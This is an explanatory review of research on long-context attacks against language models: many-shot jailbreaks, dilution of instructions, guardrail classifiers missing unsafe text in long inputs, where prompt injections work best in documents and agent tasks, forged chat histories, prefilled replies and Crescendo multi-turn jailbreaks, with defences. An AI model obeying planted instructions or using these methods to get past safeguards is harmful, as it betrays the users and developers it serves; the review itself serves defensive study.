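Dilution is harder to observe than truncation because nothing goes missing. The usual explanation starts from attention. Each attention head in a model divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens in the window, so text that gets more leaves less for the rest. Suppose the system prompt has 500 tokens, each of which gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, and the window holds N other tokens. The system prompt's share of the weight is then

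(500 × 20) / (500 × 20 + N).

In this invented example, the instruction's share of attention falls from 91% with 1,000 other tokens to 9% with 100,000. A real model has many heads that weigh text differently, so a smaller share of attention doesn't necessarily make it less obedient, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports the fullest experiment on assistants, which filled context windows of up to 128,000 tokens. The main tests used six open models: Qwen 2.5 in three sizes (7B, 14B and 72B), Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The researchers discarded any harmful request that a model would answer without an attack, which left 50. They ran each test five times, with the filler in a different order each time. GPT-4o judged the answers, after judging 96% of a trial set correctly.

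Every prompt began with an instruction, followed by the filler and then the harmful request. The researchers tried an ordinary instruction to be helpful, a hostile one claiming that the safety rules no longer applied, and a well-known jailbreak. They used the hostile instruction for most of the work, including every test of harmless or meaningless filler. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, which complied with 2% or 3% of the requests when there was no filler, were as follows:

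| Filler | Highest rate with the window at most half full | Half full (about 64,000 tokens) | Full (about 128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 49% | 4% | 85% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 32% | 1% | 79% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 0% | 33% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 68% | 21% | 85% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 61% | 0% | 76% |
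| Essays | 91% | 17% | 15% |
| Meaningless text | 56% | 29% | 95% |

The meaningless filler was the dummy Latin that printers use as a placeholder. The many-shot explanation, in which the model picks up a pattern of compliance from harmful examples, does not easily account for these results. Essays contain no such pattern, yet about 8,000 tokens of them raised the success rate to 91%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was also more vulnerable to essays (44% at most) than to harmful examples (10%).

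The number of examples mattered less than their total length, at least for Qwen 2.5 7B. With 128 long examples, enough to fill the window, the model complied 92% of the time. With 128 short examples, which took up only about 8,000 tokens, it complied 2% of the time, and the rate did not jump until 2,048 of them filled the window. The pattern was less clear for Llama 3.1 70B, which often complied when given short examples well before they filled the window.

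Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in varied examples, whereas Anthropic had found variety very important. With a full window, examples about crime alone took Llama 3.1 70B to 100%, compared with 85% for a mixed set. Examples about discrimination alone, the narrow set that had failed in Anthropic's test, reached only 43%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement. Theirs came mostly from public collections, which may have been in the models' training data, while Anthropic had generated new ones with a model that had no safety training.

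Another objection is to how Anthropic measured the effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of a harmful reply rose steadily with more examples, as the scaling law predicts, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that this probability is a poor guide to whether an attack works. The scaling law allows for such a gap, but a developer can't tell from the trend alone whether a given product is at risk.

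The researchers' test of Llama 3.1 8B before its chat training may explain part of the difference. At that stage, the model was more vulnerable to harmful examples and held up well against harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. After chat training, the pattern reversed. Meta, which makes Llama, had reported training the 3.1 models to resist many-shot attacks. Perhaps that training taught them to resist long runs of harmful examples but not other filler. If so, the many-shot explanation could be right for models without that training but wrong for these.

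### Was it really the length?

The paper concludes that context length is the main factor, but its experiments don't isolate length. Every test with harmless filler also included the hostile instruction, so those tests measured how well an attack worked inside a long prompt. The models resisted much better with the ordinary instruction. Even when the filler was harmful examples, no model complied with more than 10% of the requests until the window was more than half full. When it was full, the compliance rate was 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for the 14B model and 4% for the 72B. Llama 3.1 70B reached 78%, and the two smaller Llama models stayed at 0%. No test combined harmless filler with the ordinary instruction, which would have shown the effect of length alone.

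(These figures also complicate the idea that larger models are easier to attack. In the Llama family the largest was the weakest, and in the Qwen family it was the strongest.)

Many of the highest rates occurred in short prompts. Two harmless examples, or about 500 tokens, raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 3% to 90%, which can't be an effect of a long window. More likely, a couple of answered questions, coming after an instruction to answer everything, made another answer the natural continuation.

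Adding more filler often made the attack fail. The well-known jailbreak worked on Llama 3.1 8B 28% of the time with no examples and 93% with two, but never with 16 or more, even though these examples were harmful. On Qwen 2.5 7B, its success rate fell from 97% with no examples to 0% with 64, then returned to 97% when the window was full. Length seems to be able to dilute an attacker's instruction as well as a developer's, so an attacker can't be sure that adding filler will help, at least with these models.

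The sharp rise in the last column of the table is the best evidence for an effect of length, but the models may simply work badly near the limit of their windows. The researchers doubled the length at each step, so the rise came somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, close to the most these models could take. The Qwen models also needed a technique for stretching their windows to reach that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window was several times larger, showed no such rise when the researchers tested it with its safety filters off. With a harmless example repeated 512 times, it complied 3% of the time, compared with 29% after two repetitions.

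The figures are also less precise than they look. The five runs reordered the filler, which measures how much order matters, but all five used the same 50 requests. With only 50, the choice of requests alone gives a success rate of 50% a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is too small to explain a jump from 4% to 85%, but small differences between kinds of filler are weak evidence that the kind matters.

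### Classifiers that miss a needle

Many products also rely on a guardrail classifier to catch what the assistant's own training lets through. The classifier is usually a language model with a context window of its own, so long inputs may affect it too. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 of them, two in both a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 sets of results. (This is a different Chen from the one behind SafeEnd.)

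Their test hides a needle in a haystack. The needle is a short passage that existing safety tests label as safe or unsafe, and the haystack is text from Wikipedia that several classifiers had already passed as harmless. The researchers varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, or roughly 340 to 44,000 tokens, and checked whether each classifier still gave the right label. The table shows the share of unsafe passages that five of them caught:

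| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |

The average across the 13 classifiers, counting the two adjustable ones only in their strict setting, fell from 76% to 25%. They still labelled almost the same share of safe passages correctly, so they were mostly letting more harmful passages through. Filler made of real chats, computer code or Chinese text had a similar effect to Wikipedia text.

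WildGuard's performance collapsed partly because many of its outputs were unreadable. At the greatest length, 40% of them contained no readable verdict, and the researchers counted each of those as a mistake. A cautious product could block any input for which the classifier gives no verdict, which would stop some of these attacks but also block some innocent users. ShieldGemma 9B gave readable verdicts, but it labelled every input of 16,384 words or more as safe.

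Chen and colleagues also ran the kind of control missing from the work on assistants. They filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, so the text was just as long but nothing diluted it. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. So for these classifiers, dilution causes most of the drop in detection, and length alone causes some of it. Part of the effect of length may come from inputs longer than a classifier can properly handle.

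Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe passage at the point of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. It did not fall when copies of the passage appeared throughout the input. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised detection on long inputs from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered detection to 24%, so shortening the input helped only if the unsafe passage remained.

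Weaker attention seems to be only part of the mechanism. When the researchers took the attention heads that best picked out the unsafe passage and multiplied their attention to it by eight, detection rose by 6.4 points, a small part of the loss. The same change in randomly chosen heads didn't help, so the selected heads do matter.

Many-shot prompts are harder to explain by dilution, because they contain harmful text throughout and little harmless text to dilute it. Yet the six classifiers' average detection of such prompts fell from 93% at about 4,000 words to 39% at the longest lengths. One classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, accounts for some of the drop, because the examples in the prompt led it to produce something other than a verdict 88% of the time, but one classifier of six can't account for all of it. In-context learning may be affecting the classifiers as well as the assistants they protect.

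Having the classifier read the input in short chunks recovers much of the lost detection. It raises an alarm if any chunk seems unsafe, and chunking keeps an unsafe passage from being a tiny part of what it reads at once. Chen and colleagues measured this with F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a classifier misses unsafe text or raises false alarms. On inputs of 32,768 words, using 256-word chunks raised the six classifiers' average score from 40 to 78. On inputs of 256 words, where there was nothing to gain, the average fell from 82.7 to 81.7. When the researchers chose the chunk size to suit each classifier and input length, all six caught every many-shot prompt in the test.

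Chunking makes the classifier process more text, and it barely helped PolyGuard and the strict Qwen3Guard, which were already fairly robust. It may also miss a request that is harmful only when two distant passages are read together, because each chunk can seem harmless on its own.

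## Does it matter where in the window a text stands?

Changing the order of the text in a context window can change the model's answer. Researchers first measured this effect with benign inputs. It became a security question once outsiders could write part of the window, because the position of a planted passage or of the developer's instructions might determine which one the model follows.

### The order of examples

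Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave language models four short reviews labelled positive or negative and asked them to label new ones. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders of the four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Some orders led to accuracy above 85%, and others to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Most of the bad orders failed because the model gave nearly every review the same label.

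A good order of examples for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next size down. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the orders' scores had a correlation of 0.05, so knowing the best order for the smaller model did not help predict the best order for the larger one. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not remove the variation between orders.

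These were early models without chat training, and size did help on the easiest task. But *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of reordering examples and choosing different ones, also found that order was important and that universally good orders were hard to identify. Testing an assistant against invented examples in only one order may therefore give a misleading result.

### The middle of a long input

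The best-known result on position comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were on related subjects, so the model couldn't find the right one just by looking for the topic. They then moved the right passage around and counted how often the reply contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, the results for three of the models were as follows:

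| Position of the right passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 | LongChat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Only the right passage | 88.3% | 76.1% | 83.4% |

When the right passage was tenth of 20, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly worse than with no passages at all. Claude 1.3 was much steadier, with only about 4 points between its best and worst positions. The 20 passages came to about 3,000 tokens, which is short by later standards. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a window four times as large had almost the same accuracy at each position.

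One possible cause was that the question came after the passages, so these left-to-right models had processed every passage before they reached it. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the text. In a simpler test, looking up one random code in a list of 300, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 45.6% at the worst position to 100%. It made little difference on the Wikipedia questions. A second paper called *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the curve to training. In its experiments, training on tasks that required recall over long distances produced a bias towards the start, training on tasks that depended on recent material produced a bias towards the end, and training on both produced the dip in the middle.

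Whether newer models still handle the middle of the window poorly depends on the task. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that in a simple lookup test, Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 facts hidden in a document that nearly filled its window, regardless of their position.

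Position still matters on harder tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems among other text and tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. Some of them solved fewer problems from the middle than from the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine to within 4 points of their usual accuracy there. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers tried this on four models that had a measurable drop, and two of them stayed 10 and 12 points short. *MGAL* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, found a weak middle on questions about words and paragraphs. Most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence, though the researchers suspect that they were relying on shallow clues.

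### Hostile text in a document

A model may fail to use a legitimate passage because of where it stands in the window. If the same happens to a planted instruction, the user benefits, so a model's poor use of text in the middle of the window could in principle offer some protection.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, tested eight models on this. Each model received a user's question and a search result to answer it from. The researchers had added a second question to the search result, one that the passage also answered, and the system prompt told the model to ignore any instructions found there. They measured the damage as

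(accuracy without the injection − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it.

If accuracy on the user's question fell from 80% to 20%, for example, the drop would be 75%.

The models did worst when the injected question came at the end of the search result. The weaker models got steadily worse as the question moved from the start to the middle to the end. The three most robust models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B) were less sensitive to position, but they also did markedly worse when the question came last. Li and colleagues suggest that the weaker models concentrated on the last part of the prompt and continued from there.

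A second experiment supports this explanation. The first experiment placed the user's question above the search result, so an injection at the end of the document was also almost the last text in the window. When the researchers moved the question below the search result, the models were generally easier to defend, with the exception of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of the "end of the document" effect may therefore come from the injection's position just before the reply. The injected questions were harmless, though, so the models had no reason to refuse them, and a request to leak a file might not follow the same pattern.

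The effect also appears in longer documents and newer tests. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of an injection in a code review from 53% to 87% by moving it from the first line to the last. In résumé screening, however, the injection succeeded every time, regardless of its position.

Not every kind of attack works better near the end. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the position of a harmful request within a long harmless text also affects whether a model refuses it, but not in the way the injection results would predict. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through a long input, and found that position made little difference to the safety of GPT-oss-120b's answers at 16,000 tokens.

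### Which product comes first

Position can also matter commercially. A conversational search engine fetches several web pages, puts them in the model's window and asks the model for a recommendation, and the companies behind those pages each want to come first in it.

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) separates three influences on which product a model recommends: the product's name, the text of its page, and the page's position in the window. All three had a significant effect, but their relative importance varied a good deal between models. Even without hostile text, a model may rank a product higher than its page deserves if the search system happens to put that page in a favourable place.

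In the same study, the researchers then planted instructions in pages to promote a chosen product. The instructions reliably raised the product's rank, and they also worked on a commercial model from the search company Perplexity, which the researchers tested using websites they had set up. A seller who can write instructions into a page therefore has a more direct method than competing for a good position in the context window.

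### Early and late in a task

An agent alternates between reading sources and acting, so an injection has a position in the task as well as in a document. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 28 simulated software environments and 87 tasks that averaged about 16 steps. They planted the same type of injection at the first place the agent would read, at the second, or at a random one. Agents followed the injection more often the earlier they read it.

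They also varied the attack's position within a single tool result, which usually has several fields, such as a title, a date and a comment. Attacks in the later fields were more effective, so the best place for the attacker's text was early in the task but late in the tool result.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, published in October, tested eight agents on coding, office work and everyday tool use. They kept the wording of the injection fixed and counted only the runs in which the agent had actually read it. Within a single source, the end was again the most effective position, though by very different margins:

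| Setting | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

In coding tasks, the differences by position are too small to mean much, and the kind of file had a far larger effect. GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction in a project's README or TODO file, where programmers leave notes for each other, 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. It followed an instruction to list every file in the project 86% of the time from the README and 19% from a code file. It never deleted a system file when the instruction to do so was in a file of any kind. When the researchers put the same instructions at the end of the user's own message, it obeyed four of the seven instructions every time and deleted the system file in 66% of runs. An instruction's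 apparent author seems to matter more than its exact position.

Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect", though they acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not trust. The pattern also varied by model. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries.

To check whether reading order explained the differences between sources, the researchers used one office task in which GPT-5.4 had to read four applications. They ran it in all 24 possible orders, with five hostile goals and three positions in each application, for 1,440 runs. The injection succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the application containing it first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% of the time when the agent read that application second, third and fourth. The 95% confidence intervals overlap,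 so reading order had no clear effect.

This does not clearly contradict *ToolHazard*. The first position did have the highest success rate, and with success this rare, even a real difference would be hard to detect. In Mou and colleagues' main tests, the type of injection they used to study timing succeeded 31% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, so an effect of timing would be much easier to detect. However, their earliest and second-earliest places could be in different kinds of source, so some of the effect they attribute to timing may be due to the source.

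The same 1,440 runs are weak evidence that the source matters more than the order. Success ranged from 6.9% for Slack, a chat application, to 1.4% for Jira, a task tracker, and even those two intervals barely overlap. The coding results are much clearer, but the user had told the agent to look over the project, including any documentation, before starting work. This may have given the README extra authority, and the agent probably read it early. Nobody repeated the 24-order test on the coding tasks.

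### Three meanings of "early"

These studies don't add up to a rule such as "the end is dangerous", partly because they use "early" and "late" for different things. Suppose an agent has a system prompt of 1,000 tokens and reads twelve documents of 2,000 tokens each, and an attacker has planted a sentence at the end of the first document. (The agent's own notes are left out to keep the sum simple.)

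- In the document, the sentence is late.
- In the task, it is early, because the agent meets it in the first of twelve readings.
- In the window, its position changes. When the agent first reads it, the window holds 3,000 tokens and the sentence is the very last thing in it. After the twelfth document the window holds 25,000 tokens, and the sentence stands only 12% of the way through.

*ToolHazard*'s two findings could be compatible. Whatever an agent has just read is near the end of its window, so any injection can benefit from being recent when the agent first reads it. An injection that arrives early also leaves the agent more steps to carry it out, and the agent has done less of the user's task by then. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

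The studies also measured different outcomes, such as finding a fact, answering the wrong question, refusing a harmful request and sending a file to a stranger. Position may affect each of these differently. The models also differ greatly. GPT-5.6 and two Claude models obeyed the fixed injection used by Guo and colleagues at most 2.6% of the time in any setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it 67% of the time in coding and 65% in office work. That difference between models was larger than the effect of any change of position in these experiments. The low figures hold only for that injection's wording. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 resisted every standard injection but obeyed a specially optimised one a third of the time.

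### Laying out a prompt

For developers, the best-supported choice is to put the user's request after any retrieved text, or to repeat it there. Li and colleagues found that this usually made injections easier to resist, and the 2026 mathematics tests suggest that it also helps with ordinary tasks. The SafeEnd result is consistent with this, since its single example of a refusal worked far better after the user's question than before it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

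The order of the developer's own rules probably matters less. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent link between an instruction's position and whether the model followed it. A developer with ten rules would do better to cut some than to spend time arranging them.

Retrieving fewer documents also helps. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50, accuracy improved by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3. That small gain did not justify the added risk, because each extra passage gives outsiders another place to insert text. Format matters too. Mou and colleagues found that injections succeeded less often when tools returned structured results with labelled fields instead of free text.

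Agent developers should be most careful with sources that normally contain instructions, such as a README, because a model has good reason to follow those instructions when they are legitimate. Developers of search tools could give the model the same pages in several orders and compare the answers. If the recommended product changes with the order, the recommendation depends partly on the pages' positions.

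Developers should test a layout again when the model changes, since an order that works well for one model can work badly for the next. The test should place hostile text at the start, middle and end of each source the application reads. Developers should judge the layout by the worst result, because an attacker who can choose the position will look for the most effective one.

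## How can the earlier turns of a conversation be used against the assistant?

An attacker can use a conversation's history against the assistant by inventing some of its earlier replies or by steering a real conversation. Invented replies work because the model can't check who wrote a passage. In a steered conversation, every reply is genuine, but together the replies lead to something the assistant would have refused if the user had asked for it directly.

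### Histories that never happened

The many-shot attack also uses invented turns, but it needs dozens or hundreds of them to establish a pattern. A forged history can be much shorter, because its purpose is to make the assistant appear to have already agreed.

The model has no record of its replies apart from the transcript, so it can't check whether it wrote a turn marked as its own. A caller who supplies the history can include a false turn, and even on a chat page, a passage inside the user's message may pass for earlier conversation. In *Unmasking Context Injection*, Wei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They simulated a chat page by changing only the content of a single user message.

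Their measure is the response retrieval rate. They put an invented exchange in the message and checked whether the model would repeat the invented reply as its own earlier answer. They had first discarded any exchange that the model failed to repeat even when it arrived through the API as ordinary history. A rate of 100% therefore means that a forged turn worked as well as one in the proper place. Each test used 100 exchanges. With markers devised for the study instead of any model's real ones, the best rates were:

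| Model | Invented turns accepted as genuine |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89% |
| InternLM 7B | 82% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that InternLM did best because its developers had trained it more heavily on its own role markers.

The paper is better known for its success rates on harmful questions, which were 98% on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama 2 and 86% on Llama 3. Those figures are easy to misread, because the attack combined a false history with a second technique that disguised the wording of the request. Wei and colleagues also tested the two separately:

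| Technique | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B | InternLM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 1% | 7% | 29% |
| False history only | 4% | 1% | 92% | 73% |
| Disguised wording only | 93% | 73% | 73% | 94% |
| Both | 98% | 96% | 94% | 94% |

A false history alone defeated Vicuna but had no effect on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. GPT-4 complied 1% of the time with a false history and 61% of the time when disguised wording was added. GPT-3.5 would thus accept an invented reply as its own almost every time but still refuse the harmful request that followed, though the two tests used different versions of the model, from January 2024 and June 2023. GPT-3.5's 98% result therefore mostly reflects the disguised wording.

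The success rates are also somewhat overstated because they count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4 judged the replies instead, the rates were lower by less than 6 percentage points on average, and by up to 15. Some replies agreed to help but gave no details, and others answered a question about committing fraud with advice on preventing it.

A comparison with role-play gives better evidence that apparent authorship matters. Wei and colleagues gave four models the same messages but told them to continue a conversation that the user had supplied. Compared with a history that seemed real, this role-play lowered compliance from 92% to 77% in Vicuna 13B and from 91% to 39% in ChatGLM2 6B, but raised it from 73% to 82% in InternLM.

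### Keeping false turns out

The most obvious defence is to reject any message that contains the model's reserved markers, as OpenAI's server did. When Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's own markers, they succeeded 61% of the time, and most of the failures were messages that the server had rejected. With the markers of each of three other model families, they succeeded every time.

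Filtering exact tokens fails because the filter matches only particular strings, while the model responds to the general structure of a conversation. Developers can't list every notation the model might recognise, and they can't ban ordinary words like "user".

Llama 3 8B accepted turns in other models' markers between 73% and 95% of the time, so small models can evidently interpret at least some unfamiliar labels. This casts some doubt on Ackerman and Panickssery's suspicion that removing the genuine markers protected Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, only because such a small model couldn't interpret the substitute labels.

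Wei and colleagues discuss several other defences but did not test them:

- **Keeping the history on the server.** The provider could store each conversation and check what the caller sends against it. This would stop false turns in an API request, but callers could no longer trim the history freely to save money. It would do nothing about a forgery inside a user's message, since chat pages already keep the history on the server.
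- **Detecting the pattern.** A filter could look for text shaped like a series of chat turns, whatever the markers. It would have to allow for people who paste in a real transcript and ask for a summary.
- **Safety training.** Developers could train the model on forged histories, so that it refuses a harmful request even if it seems to have agreed earlier. This has the advantage of working when nobody notices the forgery.
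- **A new architecture.** The model could process the server's text and the user's text separately, which would address the cause. It would also be the largest change.

Some newer models can occasionally tell that a turn isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as independent or blockbuster video games, and inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion, with the lowest rate for complete invented turns, the kind at issue here. It never disowned text it had written. Only four of the eight models in this test did better than chance. A yes from Claude would therefore be good evidence of tampering, but someone has to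 ask, and Claude would usually miss the insertion.

### Starting the assistant's reply

A caller who can write the opening words of the assistant's reply doesn't need a false history, because a model tends to continue a reply that already appears to agree. In a 2026 test at the security company Trend Micro, Kien Do made 420 attempts on each model and found that every model whose interface accepted such an opening was at least slightly vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's own interface, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic's interface from Claude 4.6 onwards forbid these openings, while Google's rules vary by model. Microsoft's Azure service accepted them for OpenAI's models, so a model's exposure can depend on which company's interface is used.

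### Conversations that a user has steered

An attacker can also exploit replies that the assistant really wrote, and checking the history for forgeries does not help against this. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all at Microsoft, described one such attack, which they named Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The user begins with an innocent question on a related subject and moves towards the goal in small steps, each building on what the assistant has just written. The paper compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

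Earlier questions can make a model much more likely to comply with a later one. In one experiment, a series of three questions led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The chance of compliance was estimated from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", the usual start of a refusal. After the first two questions, the estimated chance that the model would comply with the last one was 99.9%. Without the first question, it fell to 17.3%. It fell below 1% when the last question named the swear word instead of referring back to the conversation, even with both earlier questions in place.

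A filter that judged each message alone would have detected the most harmful content in the explicit version, which the model refused anyway, and little in the version that worked. The harmful meaning was in the conversation as a whole, much of which the assistant had written.

No single sentence was responsible either. The researchers rebuilt the assistant's last reply one sentence at a time, and the chance of compliance rose as they added more. It still reached 100% even without the most influential sentence. Only one sentence interrupted the rise, the one in which the assistant remarked that the word was controversial. This is one small example on one model, but it suggests that an assistant's own caveats can help protect it later in the conversation.

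The main test used a program that had GPT-4 conduct the conversations. The program attempted 50 tasks from AdvBench, ten times each, with up to ten rounds per attempt. It succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. Its average success rate over all attempts was 56% against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. It needed fewer than five turns on most tasks in a separate set of 15.

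The researchers also attacked seven models by hand, trying ten tasks on each, with up to four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of the 69, a filter on Gemini's output blocked the result, so checking what the assistant writes can help even when every question looks innocent.

The Microsoft team reports that Crescendo did much better than many-shot jailbreaking, whose success rate averaged 37% on GPT-4. However, the team tested an approximation of Anthropic's many-shot attack, using only 100 examples from a public collection, because Anthropic had not released its code or examples. The team's program for running Crescendo could withdraw a question that the model had refused and try another, up to ten times. This made no difference on some tasks, but on others the attack did badly without it. Withdrawing a question removes the refusal from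 the conversation history, though the provider could still keep a record of it.

A successful attack can also make it easier to get answers to later questions. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, asked 15 models follow-up questions after four kinds of single-message jailbreak had succeeded. On average, between 53% and 65% of the related follow-ups also succeeded, depending on the original attack. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure was 10% to 18%. About 10% of the 320 test questions failed as opening questions but succeeded as unrelated follow-ups. This second result is weaker, because each question came up about ten times as a follow-up, and repetition alone could account for some of the gain. The researchers did not check this by asking the same questions ten times in fresh conversations.

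### Judging the whole conversation

Microsoft described its response to Crescendo in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (April 2024). Its existing filter had missed the attack because no single message was a threat. Microsoft changed the filter to read the whole conversation and found that this made the attack much less effective, even with the same detectors. It also added a separate AI system, called an AI Watchdog, to look for attacks, and updated its Copilot assistants. The Crescendo researchers had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before submitting their paper, and one organisation worked with them to improve its filters.

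Microsoft gave no success rates from before and after these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they helped. Reading more text can also make detection worse. The classifiers in the *LongGuard* tests missed more in long inputs, and splitting the text into short chunks helped them but would hide the gradual pattern of a Crescendo attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a detector processes each turn separately and then scores the conversation from the results. It reports better detection than a range of alternatives, including Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations unlike those in its training data. Attackers who adapt to the detector remain a problem for later work.

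Even a filter that reads the whole conversation can miss an attack. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that an attacker can split a task across separate conversations and combine the answers elsewhere. The provider would have to connect the conversations to see the purpose. They also found that whether a gradual attack succeeded depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised it than on context length or the number of queries. This fits the Llama 2 example, in which three short questions were enough.

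Training a model to resist single-message attacks doesn't necessarily protect it in a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful replies. Earlier work had found that this defence cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%, but in the 2025 test 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded, according to a sometimes unreliable judging model. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 resisted all 100 single-message attacks but failed 75.7% of the time when the attacker divided requests over several turns, even with a monitor checking the sequence. OLMo 3.1, which had also resisted every single-message attack, failed only 5% of the time.

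### Do newer models resist better?

Some do, but not all. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran Crescendo on 21 models with the same limits and the same judge for each, using 159 requests from HarmBench. The results for six of them were:

| Model | Crescendo success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% |
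| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% |

OpenAI's newer model resisted far better than its older one, while Meta's newer model was hardly better than its predecessor. With 159 requests, a rate near 65% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between the two Llama models could be chance. The study included no older Gemini or Claude model, so we can't tell from it how much those families improved. For GPT-5 and other commercial models, the rates may reflect filters around the model as well as its training.

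These rates are not upper limits, since a stronger gradual attack in the same study raised GPT-5's rate to 39%. A different multi-turn attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3% of the time, so how resistant a model appears depends heavily on the attack used. The study dates from May 2026 and doesn't cover models released since. The choice of judge affects Crescendo's measured success rate less than it affects those of some rival attacks. In a separate comparison on GPT-4o, requiring three judges to agree lowered Crescendo's success rate from 74% to 65%, but lowered another attack's from 87% to 18%.

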